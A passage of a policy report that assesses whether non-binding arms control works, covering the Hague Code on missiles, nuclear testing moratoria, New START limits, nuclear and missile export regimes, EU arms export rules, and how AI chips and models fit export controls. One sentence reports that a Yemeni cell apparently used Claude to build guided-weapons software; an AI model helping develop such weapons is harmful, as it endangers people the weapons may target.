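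The restraint clause has not prevented the use of missiles in war either. Russia, a subscriber, fired 13 ballistic missiles and one medium-range Oreshnik at Ukraine in early January 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting of the Hague Code* (2026). Weeks later the United States, also a subscriber, used its Precision Strike Missile in combat for the first time, against Iran. Iran, which has never subscribed, fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of that war, according to an estimate in the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *HCOC Newsletter* (2026). The code was written for peacetime programmes and tests, so none of these attacks clearly breached it.

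Launch notices are the most plausible example of the code changing behaviour. Washington and Moscow had already been notifying each other of launches since 1988, so the code mainly added a much larger group of recipients, including states that have no early-warning satellites or radars and would otherwise learn of a test from the news.

### Binding agreements between rivals

Three pairs of rivals or neighbours have made binding agreements to notify each other of launches. The table compares them with the code, using Maitre's account of their scope. Maitre dates the Russian-Chinese agreement to 2010, but others give 2009.

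| Agreement | Who receives the notice | Ballistic missiles covered | Space launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States–Soviet Union, 1988 | The other party | Intercontinental and submarine-launched | No |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | The other party | Ballistic missiles, with limits on the test's trajectory and impact zone | No |
| Russia–China, 2009 | The other party | Only certain ranges and launch directions | Yes |
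| Hague Code, 2002 (not binding) | All other subscribers | No range limit in the text, but practice varies | Yes |

The binding agreements cover fewer launches than the code, and under each one a country notifies only one other government. But that government is the one most likely to mistake a test for an attack, and the terms are more exact than the code's. The 1988 agreement, for example, requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. The agreements have also lasted. India and Pakistan renewed theirs in 2011, Russia and China renewed theirs in 2020, and the American-Russian one is still in effect.

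It is hard to say how much of this is due to legal force, because the binding agreements are also bilateral and more precise. One clue is that when Washington and Moscow had to decide what the code's broader promise required of them, they applied the 500 km threshold from their existing agreement.

None of the four covers cruise missiles. Maitre sees this as a gap and cites India's accidental launch of a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan in 2022. The example is a poor fit, because nobody can give advance notice of an accident. The two countries would need a quick way to explain an accidental launch after it has happened.

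### China's test of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. It came down about 300 km east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources. Australia, New Zealand and Japan received only short notice (MarineLink, *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test*, 2026). The US State Department complained that China had notified it just hours before the launch and left out key details (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026). China's defence ministry, however, said that giving notice showed the "openness and transparency" of its armed forces (Global Times, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*, 2026).

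On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries responded with a joint statement at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva. The *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on all states, and nuclear-weapon states in particular, to announce launches of intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and space rockets at least 24 hours ahead, with the same basic details as a notice under the code. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as "political". He said China had sent some notices voluntarily and that neither this practice nor the Hague Code bound it, according to the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026).

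The 41 governments were asking China to do more than the code's subscribers have committed to do. The code recommends early notice but sets no minimum, and Russia's notice in 2021 was about as late as China's. Russia and India, which both subscribe to the code, did not join the statement.

Still, China warned several governments even though it had made no commitment to them under the code. The practice of giving notice may be spreading beyond the subscribers. Or China may simply have wanted to keep anyone from mistaking its missile for an attack, a reason it would have had without the code.

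### Criticisms and proposals for reform

The code has no means of verification because its drafters gave that up to reach agreement quickly. Launches are hard to hide from the United States, whose satellites can detect their heat, and amateur observers track many space launches. But most subscribers have no such satellites and depend on what others choose to tell them.

In 2025 a group of young researchers working with the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique proposed publishing the annual declarations, after a delay if necessary, so that independent researchers could compare them with known launches. One objection is that exclusive access to this information gives states a reason to subscribe. The group answers that subscribers would still be the only ones to see notices in real time. Publication would require few resources, and it would at least show which subscribers file declarations.

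The same group wants subscribers to define which launches need a notice and how early it must arrive. This would deal with the late Russian notice, the sounding rockets and the short-range missiles, but it conflicts with the American preference for letting each state interpret the code for itself.

Cruise missiles are harder to cover. Several nuclear-armed states had deployed nuclear versions by 2002, but the drafters had no agreed definition of a cruise missile, and armed forces use conventional ones in large numbers. The United States reportedly fired 802 Tomahawks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and no government would announce such strikes in advance. One proposal is to ask states to give notice only of tests of cruise missiles designed to carry weapons of mass destruction. This relies on good faith, because conventional and nuclear cruise missiles can look much the same. Diplomats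 discussed cruise missiles again, along with drones and light aircraft, at a workshop in Vienna in February 2026 (VCDNP (2026)).

The code's narrow scope also gives states a reason not to subscribe. Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and Iran, among others, may see it as a Western attempt to limit the weapons of poorer countries while ignoring more advanced Western ones. Most non-subscribers have hinted that they might reconsider if the code covered more. But these hints don't commit them to anything, and they would have to do more under a wider code than under the one they have already refused.

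Governments in the Middle East also worry that they would have to reveal their activities while their rivals revealed nothing. The code's defenders reply that a state would lose almost nothing by joining alone, because the code requires so little information. This is probably true, but it also means that the state's neighbours would learn little.

The Hague Code applies to governments, so it doesn't cover armed groups. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique says that an engineering cell in Yemen, probably linked to the Houthi movement, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to develop software for guided weapons. One of the cell's projects was a ballistic missile with a range of at least 2,000 km.

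Some of the drafters feared that the code would legitimise missile programmes, because a government could subscribe, file its reports and present its missiles as approved. Early drafts offered incentives to states that gave up ballistic missiles, and a state might have used these to get help with its programme. The final text says only that states "may wish to consider" cooperating. It also warns that space programmes can conceal missile programmes, and says that the reporting measures do not justify any missile programme. A government therefore cannot use the code as a legal excuse for its missiles, but it can still claim that subscribing makes them respectable. India has subscribed without giving up its nuclear missiles, as the code allows.

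Any change to the text needs the consensus of the subscribers present at a meeting, and by 2025 they had never revised it. The drafters had expected to build on it, but in the words of the analyst William Alberque, the "floor became the ceiling". The young researchers suggest avoiding the need for consensus with an optional protocol on cruise missiles and drones, which willing states could accept even if others did not. The model is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties chose in the 1990s whether to accept stricter rules on landmines. An optional protocol would achieve little unless the states that own the missiles joined it.

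Space launches may offer an easier start. The code's transparency rules refer to expendable rockets, and in May 2026 experts in Vienna discussed extending notifications to reusable ones. The European Union favours using the code's links with space to develop it, and has offered to support informal talks between the annual meetings. The 74 delegations at the 2026 meeting adopted a press release and, for the first time, set up a troika of the past, present and next chairs, so that work on the code no longer starts afresh each year.

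## Have nuclear-armed states kept promises of restraint made without a treaty?

The Hague Code mostly asks governments to announce launches they already plan to make. Nuclear-armed states have made bigger promises without a treaty in force, including to destroy thousands of weapons and to stop nuclear tests. They have kept many of these promises, but usually when the weapons or tests had already lost much of their value to them.

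### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons meant for the battlefield, such as artillery shells, mines and depth bombs. In 1991 the United States had nearly 5,000 of them overseas, mostly assigned to NATO. Estimates of the Soviet stockpile ran from 12,000 to almost 21,700. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and President George H. W. Bush feared that the Kremlin would lose control of its arsenal.

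On 27 September 1991 Bush announced, without proposing talks, that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in "normal circumstances", which left it free to put them back in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* sets out these pledges and the Soviet replies.

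Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised that the Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells, its nuclear mines and the warheads for its tactical missiles. It would also move the tactical weapons on its ships and multipurpose submarines into central storage, along with its air defence missile warheads, and destroy a "portion" of those warheads. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Boris Yeltsin confirmed these promises for Russia and added that it would eliminate a third of its sea-based tactical weapons, half of its air defence warheads and half of its airborne tactical weapons.

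The United States completed its withdrawals within the year and by 2003 had destroyed the weapons, around 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missiles. Its tactical stockpile fell below 1,000 by the mid-1990s. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised in December 1991 to send all the tactical weapons on their soil to Russia by July 1992, and all three did. These transfers may have been the most valuable result, since the alternative was thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered among new states.

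The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives moved quickly partly because the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, did not have to negotiate an agreement. They also did not have to define a tactical weapon or count how many each side had. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) classes the initiatives among measures that a government can take without its legislature's approval.

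The weapons were also losing their purpose. With the Warsaw Pact gone, an American nuclear shell fired from West Germany would have landed in Germany or in a country that was no longer an enemy. Bush acted before he had any Soviet promise, so the American cuts are poor evidence that a political promise can make a government give up something it wants. The Soviet reply is better evidence, because Gorbachev matched Bush's categories within days and is very unlikely to have announced the same list that week without the American speech. But he too had reason to fear losing control of the weapons.

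Nobody ever verified the Russian part. There were no inspections, and Russia published little. Outside estimates of the stockpile differed by almost 10,000 weapons, so other governments could not work out how many "half" or "a third" would be.

In 2007 a Russian general, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said that tactical weapons had been cut by 50% in the air force, 60% in the missile defence troops and 30% on the navy's nuclear submarines. If accurate, these figures come close to what Yeltsin promised, with the navy a little short. But Verkhovtsev spoke of "removing" the ground forces' weapons, which Gorbachev had promised to eliminate. The Russian foreign ministry had also stopped short of claiming full compliance, saying that Russia had "practically" carried out all the reductions, as the Arms Control Association reported.

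The US State Department complained in 2005 that Russia had never said publicly what became of its artillery shells, mines and air defence warheads. Its 2017 compliance report no longer raised the matter, but its *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020) again had a separate section on the initiatives. That report generally uses "violation" for breaches of law, which may give rise to legal remedies, and describes a state that breaks a politically binding promise as "not adhering" to it.

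The United States and Russia agreed in 1997 to explore further measures on tactical nuclear weapons, but no measures followed. Russia still had about 1,850 of these weapons in 2017. In June 2023 President Putin said that Russia had delivered the first tactical warheads to Belarus. By his account, then, the withdrawal of these weapons to Russian soil had lasted about three decades.

### Who stopped testing, and who did not

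Early moratoria on nuclear tests were short. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. It stopped again unilaterally in 1985, then resumed in 1987 because the United States had kept testing. France declared a moratorium in 1992, but a new president, Jacques Chirac, ended it in 1995 to carry out a final series of tests in the South Pacific.

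The present halt in testing has lasted much longer, and it is supported by a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, points out that signatories are already legally obliged not to act against the treaty's object and purpose. The moratoria of the P5, the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, are therefore not purely voluntary.

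| State | Last test | Moratorium | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1990 (as the Soviet Union) | 1991 | Signed, withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | 1991 | 1992, when its test site in Nevada closed to it | Ratified |
| United States | 1992 | 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| France | 1996 | 1992–1995, and again from 1996 | Ratified |
| China | 1996 | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
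| India | 1998 | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 2017 | 2018, renounced in 2020 | Not signed |

Since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have conducted declared nuclear tests, and none of them had signed it. Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and has never acknowledged a test.

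This record is less impressive than it looks, because some of these states gave up little by promising not to test. The United States carried out more than half of the 2,000 or so nuclear explosions in history and can use the data in computer simulations. American energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that they see no technical or military need to test. A halt to testing also preserves the lead of the two countries that learned most from it.

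China has carried out 45 known nuclear tests and is expanding its arsenal fast. Rusten thinks it would arguably gain much more from new tests than the United States or Russia would. The US government now says that China has broken its testing moratorium. If China has in fact kept it, that is the best evidence in this field that a government will keep a promise even when it would gain by breaking it.

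### What the monitoring network can see

A state that returned to full-scale nuclear testing could not hide it. The organisation preparing for the treaty has 307 of a planned 337 stations and laboratories running. Some record tremors in the ground, others listen for sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

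Small tests are harder to detect. A state can muffle the shock by setting off its device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that decoupling in rock could reduce the apparent size of a test by a factor of 20 to 40. A 500-tonne explosion would then look like one of 12 to 25 tonnes. Seismologists may still detect an event that small at a known test site, where they can compare it with records of old explosions, but they may not be able to tell what caused it.

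In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. China called this an outright lie. Floyd (2026) then confirmed that the monitoring network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that day, far below its 500-tonne threshold, but said that the data were not enough to determine their cause. Seismologists at NORSAR in Norway found a pattern that can point to an explosion, but small earthquakes can produce it too, so they could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

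A test this small could still have been useful. The National Academies study judged that explosions under 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and simple low-yield designs, and that somewhat larger ones could help improve more advanced designs. A state that cheats can therefore make limited gains, and its cheating is unlikely to be proven. The uncertainty also hurts a government that keeps its word, because it cannot prove that it has not tested.

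Inspectors could settle many such disputes by visiting the site, but the treaty allows this only once it is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's interview with Floyd, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Rusten proposes that, until the treaty is in force, the P5 agree to have neutron detectors at their old test sites. A detector next to an experiment can show whether it produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, the criterion the treaty's negotiators agreed on for a banned test.

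### The moratorium since October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". President Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. It was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Within days his energy secretary said there would be no nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless told his military to prepare options for testing. China said it would keep its testing moratorium.

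That same autumn the United States cast the only vote against the yearly UN resolution supporting the test ban treaty, while 168 countries voted in favour. Rusten did not think the administration had settled the question of explosive tests.

A year later, in October 2026, no state was openly breaking the ban on testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium but said that Russia still observed it, according to state broadcaster RT's *Захарова* (2026). In November Russia's envoy in Vienna repeated that Moscow would respond if the United States or anyone else resumed testing (RT's *Ульянов*, 2026).

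Governments refrain from testing largely because each expects the others to follow if it tests. But a promise to test only "on an equal basis" lets a government count an unproven accusation as the other side's first test. If officials in Washington believe that China tested in 2020, they can present an American test as a reply, and Russia has promised to respond if the United States tests.

Even attempts to improve detection can add to the suspicion. In September 2026 the NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to recognise small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Russia and others had already questioned similar experiments in 2023 and 2024. More hopefully, the US has been seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, as Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October.

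### Keeping to New START without New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried, but the visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said that it would stay within the limits. In a report summarised in Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*, the State Department objected that the United States could no longer verify Russia's compliance.

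New START was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be extended again. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe its limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States gave no formal answer, and Ifft and Goodby (2025) described the signals from Washington as mixed. When the treaty lapsed on 5 February, Trump rejected an extension and called for a new and better treaty. The following week, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay under the old limits as long as the United States did.

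This promise is weaker than it looks, because satellite images show silos, submarines and bombers but not how many warheads each missile carries. The page for the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* gives a 2025 estimate of about 1,700 deployed US warheads in a stockpile of some 3,700. (The deployed figure is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.) Either country could therefore load stored warheads onto existing missiles, and the other would have to rely on its spies to find out.

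Loading warheads takes time and money, so both governments have reasons not to rush. If warhead numbers stay roughly where they were, it will be hard to tell whether the Russian promise contributed. Nothing had replaced the treaty by October 2026.

### A promise that no act can break

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985. The five leaders also said that their nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes and that none of them were aimed at one another or at any other state.

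Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and on 27 February he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. In November 2024 he approved a doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. China kept expanding its arsenal at a pace that Rusten calls unprecedented, and the United States kept replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers.

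None of this broke the promise, because it wasn't nuclear war. Russia even reaffirmed the statement in November 2022. The sentence does not require a government to withdraw any weapon, avoid any alert or refrain from any threat, so a government can sign it without changing anything. The line about targeting is more specific but no easier to check, and crews can retarget a missile within minutes.

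Defenders of such statements say that they give other governments words to use against a signatory. This claim has some support, since in November 2022 the G20, which includes Russia and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". But China and India had their own reasons to want Russia to hold back, and nobody can show that the January statement influenced them. Reagan and Gorbachev's version is better remembered because a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles followed two years later.

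### Can a nuclear-armed state be responsible?

Since 2022 Western governments have often contrasted their own conduct with Russia's. That year Britain, France and the United States published a list of responsible practices for nuclear-armed states, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The idea that some nuclear-armed states are responsible is much older than that list and is contested.

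BASIC, a think tank in London, has run a programme on nuclear responsibilities with the University of Birmingham for several years. Sebastian Brixey-Williams and Nicholas Wheeler set out its approach in 2020. Talks between states with and without nuclear weapons tend to consist of accusations, they observe, so they ask participants to begin with their own country and work out what it is responsible for and to whom. Officials who disagree completely about deterrence may still find that they share some duties, such as preventing accidents or keeping communication open in a crisis. The programme has brought Indians and Pakistanis into such conversations.

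Supporters of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons object that nobody can possess such weapons responsibly. A warhead kills the same number of people whether or not its owner has good procedures. They argue that talk of responsible ownership shifts attention from the weapons to their owners' conduct, and makes it easier for the P5 to put off the disarmament that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges them to pursue.

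A moratorium on nuclear testing helped India gain acceptance while keeping its arsenal. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it declared the moratorium after testing in 1998. In 2005 a joint statement with the United States described India as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from a rule that had barred most nuclear trade with it. Kim Jong Un also called North Korea a responsible nuclear weapons state, in May 2016, but the country tested a bomb that September.

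The BASIC programme partly answers this objection by discussing responsibilities without awarding anyone the title of responsible state. Countries without nuclear weapons also take part, and they can list disarmament among the duties of those that have them. But a government that wants the title will probably claim it anyway. The objection is strongest against texts that praise their signatories and weakest against specific duties, such as accepting a neutron detector at a test site. Even a state that wants nuclear weapons abolished would be safer if nuclear-armed states accepted such duties in the meantime.

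## Have voluntary rules on nuclear materials and arms exports changed practice?

Voluntary rules on radioactive sources, reactor parts, drones and rifles have changed laws and licensing procedures in many countries, but they have been much less reliable when a government badly wanted a particular sale. Unlike a testing moratorium, which limits what a government does with its own weapons, these rules concern goods that governments allow companies to sell.

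### Radioactive sources

Radioactive sources are small pieces of radioactive material, usually sealed in metal, that hospitals use to treat cancer and factories use to inspect welds. A lost source can kill whoever picks it up, and a terrorist could scatter one with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". During the 1990s governments grew worried about sources that no regulator was tracking. In September 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear work, approved a code of conduct for radioactive sources.

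The IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* covers the three most dangerous of five categories of source. Under the code, each state should have a law on sources, a regulator to license and inspect them, and a national register of at least the top two categories. Guidance on exports followed in 2004. If a Canadian company sells a powerful cobalt source to a hospital in Ghana, for example, the Canadian regulator should check that the hospital is allowed to hold the source and that Ghana can supervise it, and should ask Ghana's government for consent. Ghana should then receive notice before shipment. To make this easier, governments name contact points and publish answers to a questionnaire about their procedures.

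A government declares its support by writing to the IAEA's director general. By August 2025, 153 states had done so, up from 137 at an earlier IAEA count. According to the IAEA in 2025, only 75 had separately pledged to follow the 2017 guidance on disused sources, which no longer bring in income but cost money to dispose of.

Dozens of governments seem to have written the letter without having a law that explicitly requires radioactive sources to be secured. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, searched the laws of all UN members and found such a duty in 104 countries. That is fewer than have written the letter, though the two counts may come from different years. *Nuclear Security Conditions Are Regressing in Dozens of Countries* (2023), by the American non-profit NTI, found minimal progress on the security of sources since 2020 and called for basic laws against theft. In a wider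 assessment of 175 countries and Taiwan, NTI judged many sources more vulnerable to theft than the materials for nuclear weapons.

Radioactive sources still go missing. In 2025, 34 of the 145 states participating in the IAEA's incident database reported 236 cases of lost, stolen or otherwise uncontrolled material, up from 147 the year before. More than half of the reported thefts happened during transport, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). These numbers cannot be used to judge whether the code works, because a country that sets up a proper register will discover more losses.

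Few governments gain anything by losing track of a radiotherapy machine, so weak compliance here probably comes from a lack of money, staff and attention, as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Sellers of nuclear equipment have a stronger reason to break a rule, because a refused sale may go to a competitor. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments met in London the following year. Their group now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China.

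The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, but members commit to applying them through national law. The group has two control lists (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The first covers goods designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and the second covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. A company that wants to export a listed item needs a licence from its own government, and the group does not vote on licences.

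Suppose German officials refuse to license the sale of a vacuum furnace because they suspect that the buyer works for a weapons programme. Germany notifies the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If the buyer then approaches a Japanese company, Japan should consult Germany before approving the sale. These denial notices make it easier to refuse, since a government has some assurance that a rival will not take the order. Under a 2012 amendment (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2012), members should be especially cautious about sensitive exports to a country if more than one of them has an active denial notice against a buyer there.

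The lists can omit goods that are useful for making nuclear weapons. The original 1978 list had no dual-use goods, and Iraq bought such goods and used them to build the listed equipment it could not buy. The group added the second list in 1992, after Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came to light. In 2004 it added a "catch-all" rule, which lets officials block the export of an unlisted item if they think it is meant for such a programme.

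The group's clearest success and clearest failure both concern India. In 1992 the members agreed to make significant new nuclear sales to states outside the P5 only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspections of all its nuclear activities. India kept its weapons facilities closed to inspectors, so the rule blocked most nuclear trade with it for 16 years. That meant significant lost business for companies that wanted to sell reactors to a huge country short of electricity.

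The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) ended the ban that September. It lets members supply Indian civil facilities that the IAEA inspects, while military facilities stay closed to inspectors. In return, India promised to separate its civil and military facilities, tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The ban had therefore given India a reason to make some commitments. But the group waived its main condition for the country whose 1974 test had led to the group's creation. Every member had to agree to the exemption, so it counts as a rule change and does not appear as a violation in any compliance record.

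The members have been firmer about who may join. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they have turned down India and Pakistan because neither belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Missiles and drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members drafted the Hague Code, works similarly. Seven governments set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, along with their main parts. Members should approach any such sale with a "strong presumption of denial" and may allow one only on rare occasions. They have more freedom to export a second category of smaller systems and dual-use parts. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) explains that the guidelines are politically binding and leave every decision to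 the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement".

For years the United States treated large drones such as the Reaper as missiles under these rules. It sold them to a few close allies, including Britain and France, but buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and some Eastern European countries struggled to get them, according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025). This lost American manufacturers business, so the rules did make a government give up something it valued.

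In 2017 the United States began asking the other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to relax its guidelines for some drones, but the regime decides by consensus and the members did not agree. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat large drones slower than 800 km/h as part of the less sensitive category. The announcement followed years of lobbying by arms manufacturers (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). The Biden administration kept the policy and added more flexibility in January 2025. That September the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. The decision could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper drones, according to Kuramitsu (2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

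Supporters of the change argue that American restraint mostly helped other sellers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) cites reports that China and the United Arab Emirates also export drones in the most tightly restricted category. Neither country is a member of the regime, although China agreed in 1992 to follow its guidelines. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes loosening the rules further and treats the spread of American missiles and drones to chosen partners as part of the solution.

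It is unclear how much the new policy will help anyone deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and two RAND studies played down the danger. Van Diepen objected in 2018 that members might later use the same reasoning to relax controls on conventionally armed cruise and ballistic missiles. His concern seems justified, because the United States loosened a central rule without changing its text or, by its own interpretation, breaking it, and any other member could do the same.

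Consensus has also made the lists slow to change. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has vetoed additions to the lists of the groups it belongs to, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. Governments have partly got around this by acting outside the groups. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use technology, discussed controls on quantum computers and semiconductors that the group could not adopt. The EU and a growing number of states then put such controls into their own law.

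### European arms exports before and after 2008

The European Union's code on arms exports offers a rare chance to compare the same rules before and after they became binding. EU members adopted it in 1998, partly because of revelations that some of them had secretly armed Iraq. It set out eight criteria for judging an export, including human rights in the buyer's country and the risk to regional peace. A government that refused a licence notified the others, and any that wanted to approve the same sale had to consult it first. Each government still made its own licensing decisions.

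Officials agreed the text of a binding version in June 2005, but it then stalled. In March 2008 the European Parliament's *Resolution on the EU code of conduct on arms exports* (2008) deplored the impasse. Governments adopted the binding text, called a Common Position, that December. Its criteria were nearly the same as the code's, with an added reference to the laws of war. No EU institution can overrule a licence or punish a government for granting one. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the Common Position increased legal obligation but added little precision and no outside authority.

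The EU's voluntary code of conduct on arms exports changed how governments handled exports. It introduced annual reports, which parliaments and campaigners could check. *The Impact on Domestic Policy of the EU Code of Conduct* (Bromley 2008), a SIPRI study of the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain, found that the code had set agreed norms and given critics a way to press governments to uphold them. But many pressures outside the code still affected licensing, and Bromley did not expect a binding text to change that.

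An effect on the weapons trade itself is harder to find. Erickson, a political scientist, compared European arms transfers between 1990 and 2010 with buyers' human rights records. Briefly, in the early 2000s, countries with the best records received small arms more often than those with the worst, but this pattern later reversed. Countries with "bad" records consistently received more major weapons than those with the best, while the amount that countries with "very bad" records received did not differ significantly from the best. The data end two years after the Common Position was adopted, which is too early to judge its effect.

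In *Arms exports and human rights* (Social Europe, 2023), Chiara Bonaiuti calculates, over a longer period, what share of each country's major weapons exports went to states that Freedom House rates "not free".

| Exporter | Share to "not free" states, 1990–2000 | Share, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 26.9% | 57.3% |
| France | 28.8% | 50% |
| Italy | 3.1% | 36.4% |
| Sweden | 4% | 34.5% |
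| Germany | 2.6% | 26.2% |

All five shares rose, most steeply in the three countries with the stricter national laws. The rules may still have had an effect, because other changes could have raised the shares. Freedom House has rated more countries "not free" since 2006, and rich authoritarian states have been buying more weapons. Bonaiuti also finds that the EU's share was always below the world's between 2004 and 2021, and credits European rules with the difference. That is possible, but her comparison begins six years after the code was adopted, so the gap may be older than the rules.

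During the war in Yemen, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden refused some sales to the countries fighting there, while France and Britain kept supplying them under the same eight criteria. The text is binding, but it can support either choice because it lets each government decide what counts as a "clear risk". Court cases are better evidence that making the criteria binding mattered, since judges in several EU countries have relied on the criteria to review export decisions. In 2025 the EU amended the Common Position. According to SIPRI (2026), the changes strengthened the wording on risk assessment but also aimed to make joint arms production and transfers to Ukraine easier.

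### Which of these features does AI share?

These rules deal mainly with physical goods, which someone has to make and ship. The most sensitive goods have few suppliers, so a small group can agree to refuse a buyer. Governments also had licensing offices, or knew how to set them up, and national laws that made it a crime for a company to export goods after being refused a licence.

The advanced chips that train and run AI models have all of these features. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2018, often going beyond the lists that the export control groups had agreed. But SIPRI warns that the Trump administration has also used export controls as leverage in trade talks, and that China has retaliated with controls on critical minerals. Other governments have less reason to honour a refusal to export if they suspect its purpose is commercial.

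A trained AI model is a file, so a seller can keep the original and send a copy across a border without customs officers seeing it. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a denial notice comes too late. Few companies can train the most capable models, but far more people can adapt a published one. Licensing offices have some experience with intangible goods, because the nuclear and missile control lists already include software and technical knowledge. In 2025 the Nuclear Suppliers Group finished revising its advice on controlling such transfers.

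A useful list entry for AI is also hard to write. Engineers can calculate whether a drone can carry 500 kg for 300 km, however it is used, but the same language model can summarise hospital records or reports from an early-warning radar. Brockmann and colleagues find that many emerging technologies develop too fast, and have too few technical standards, for the missile regime to define them well. A catch-all rule based on the buyer's purpose would avoid the need for a definition, but officials would have to know that purpose.

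National law is also weaker for military AI, where it would matter most for nuclear weapons. The EU and other governments have begun to adopt enforceable rules for civilian AI, but the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

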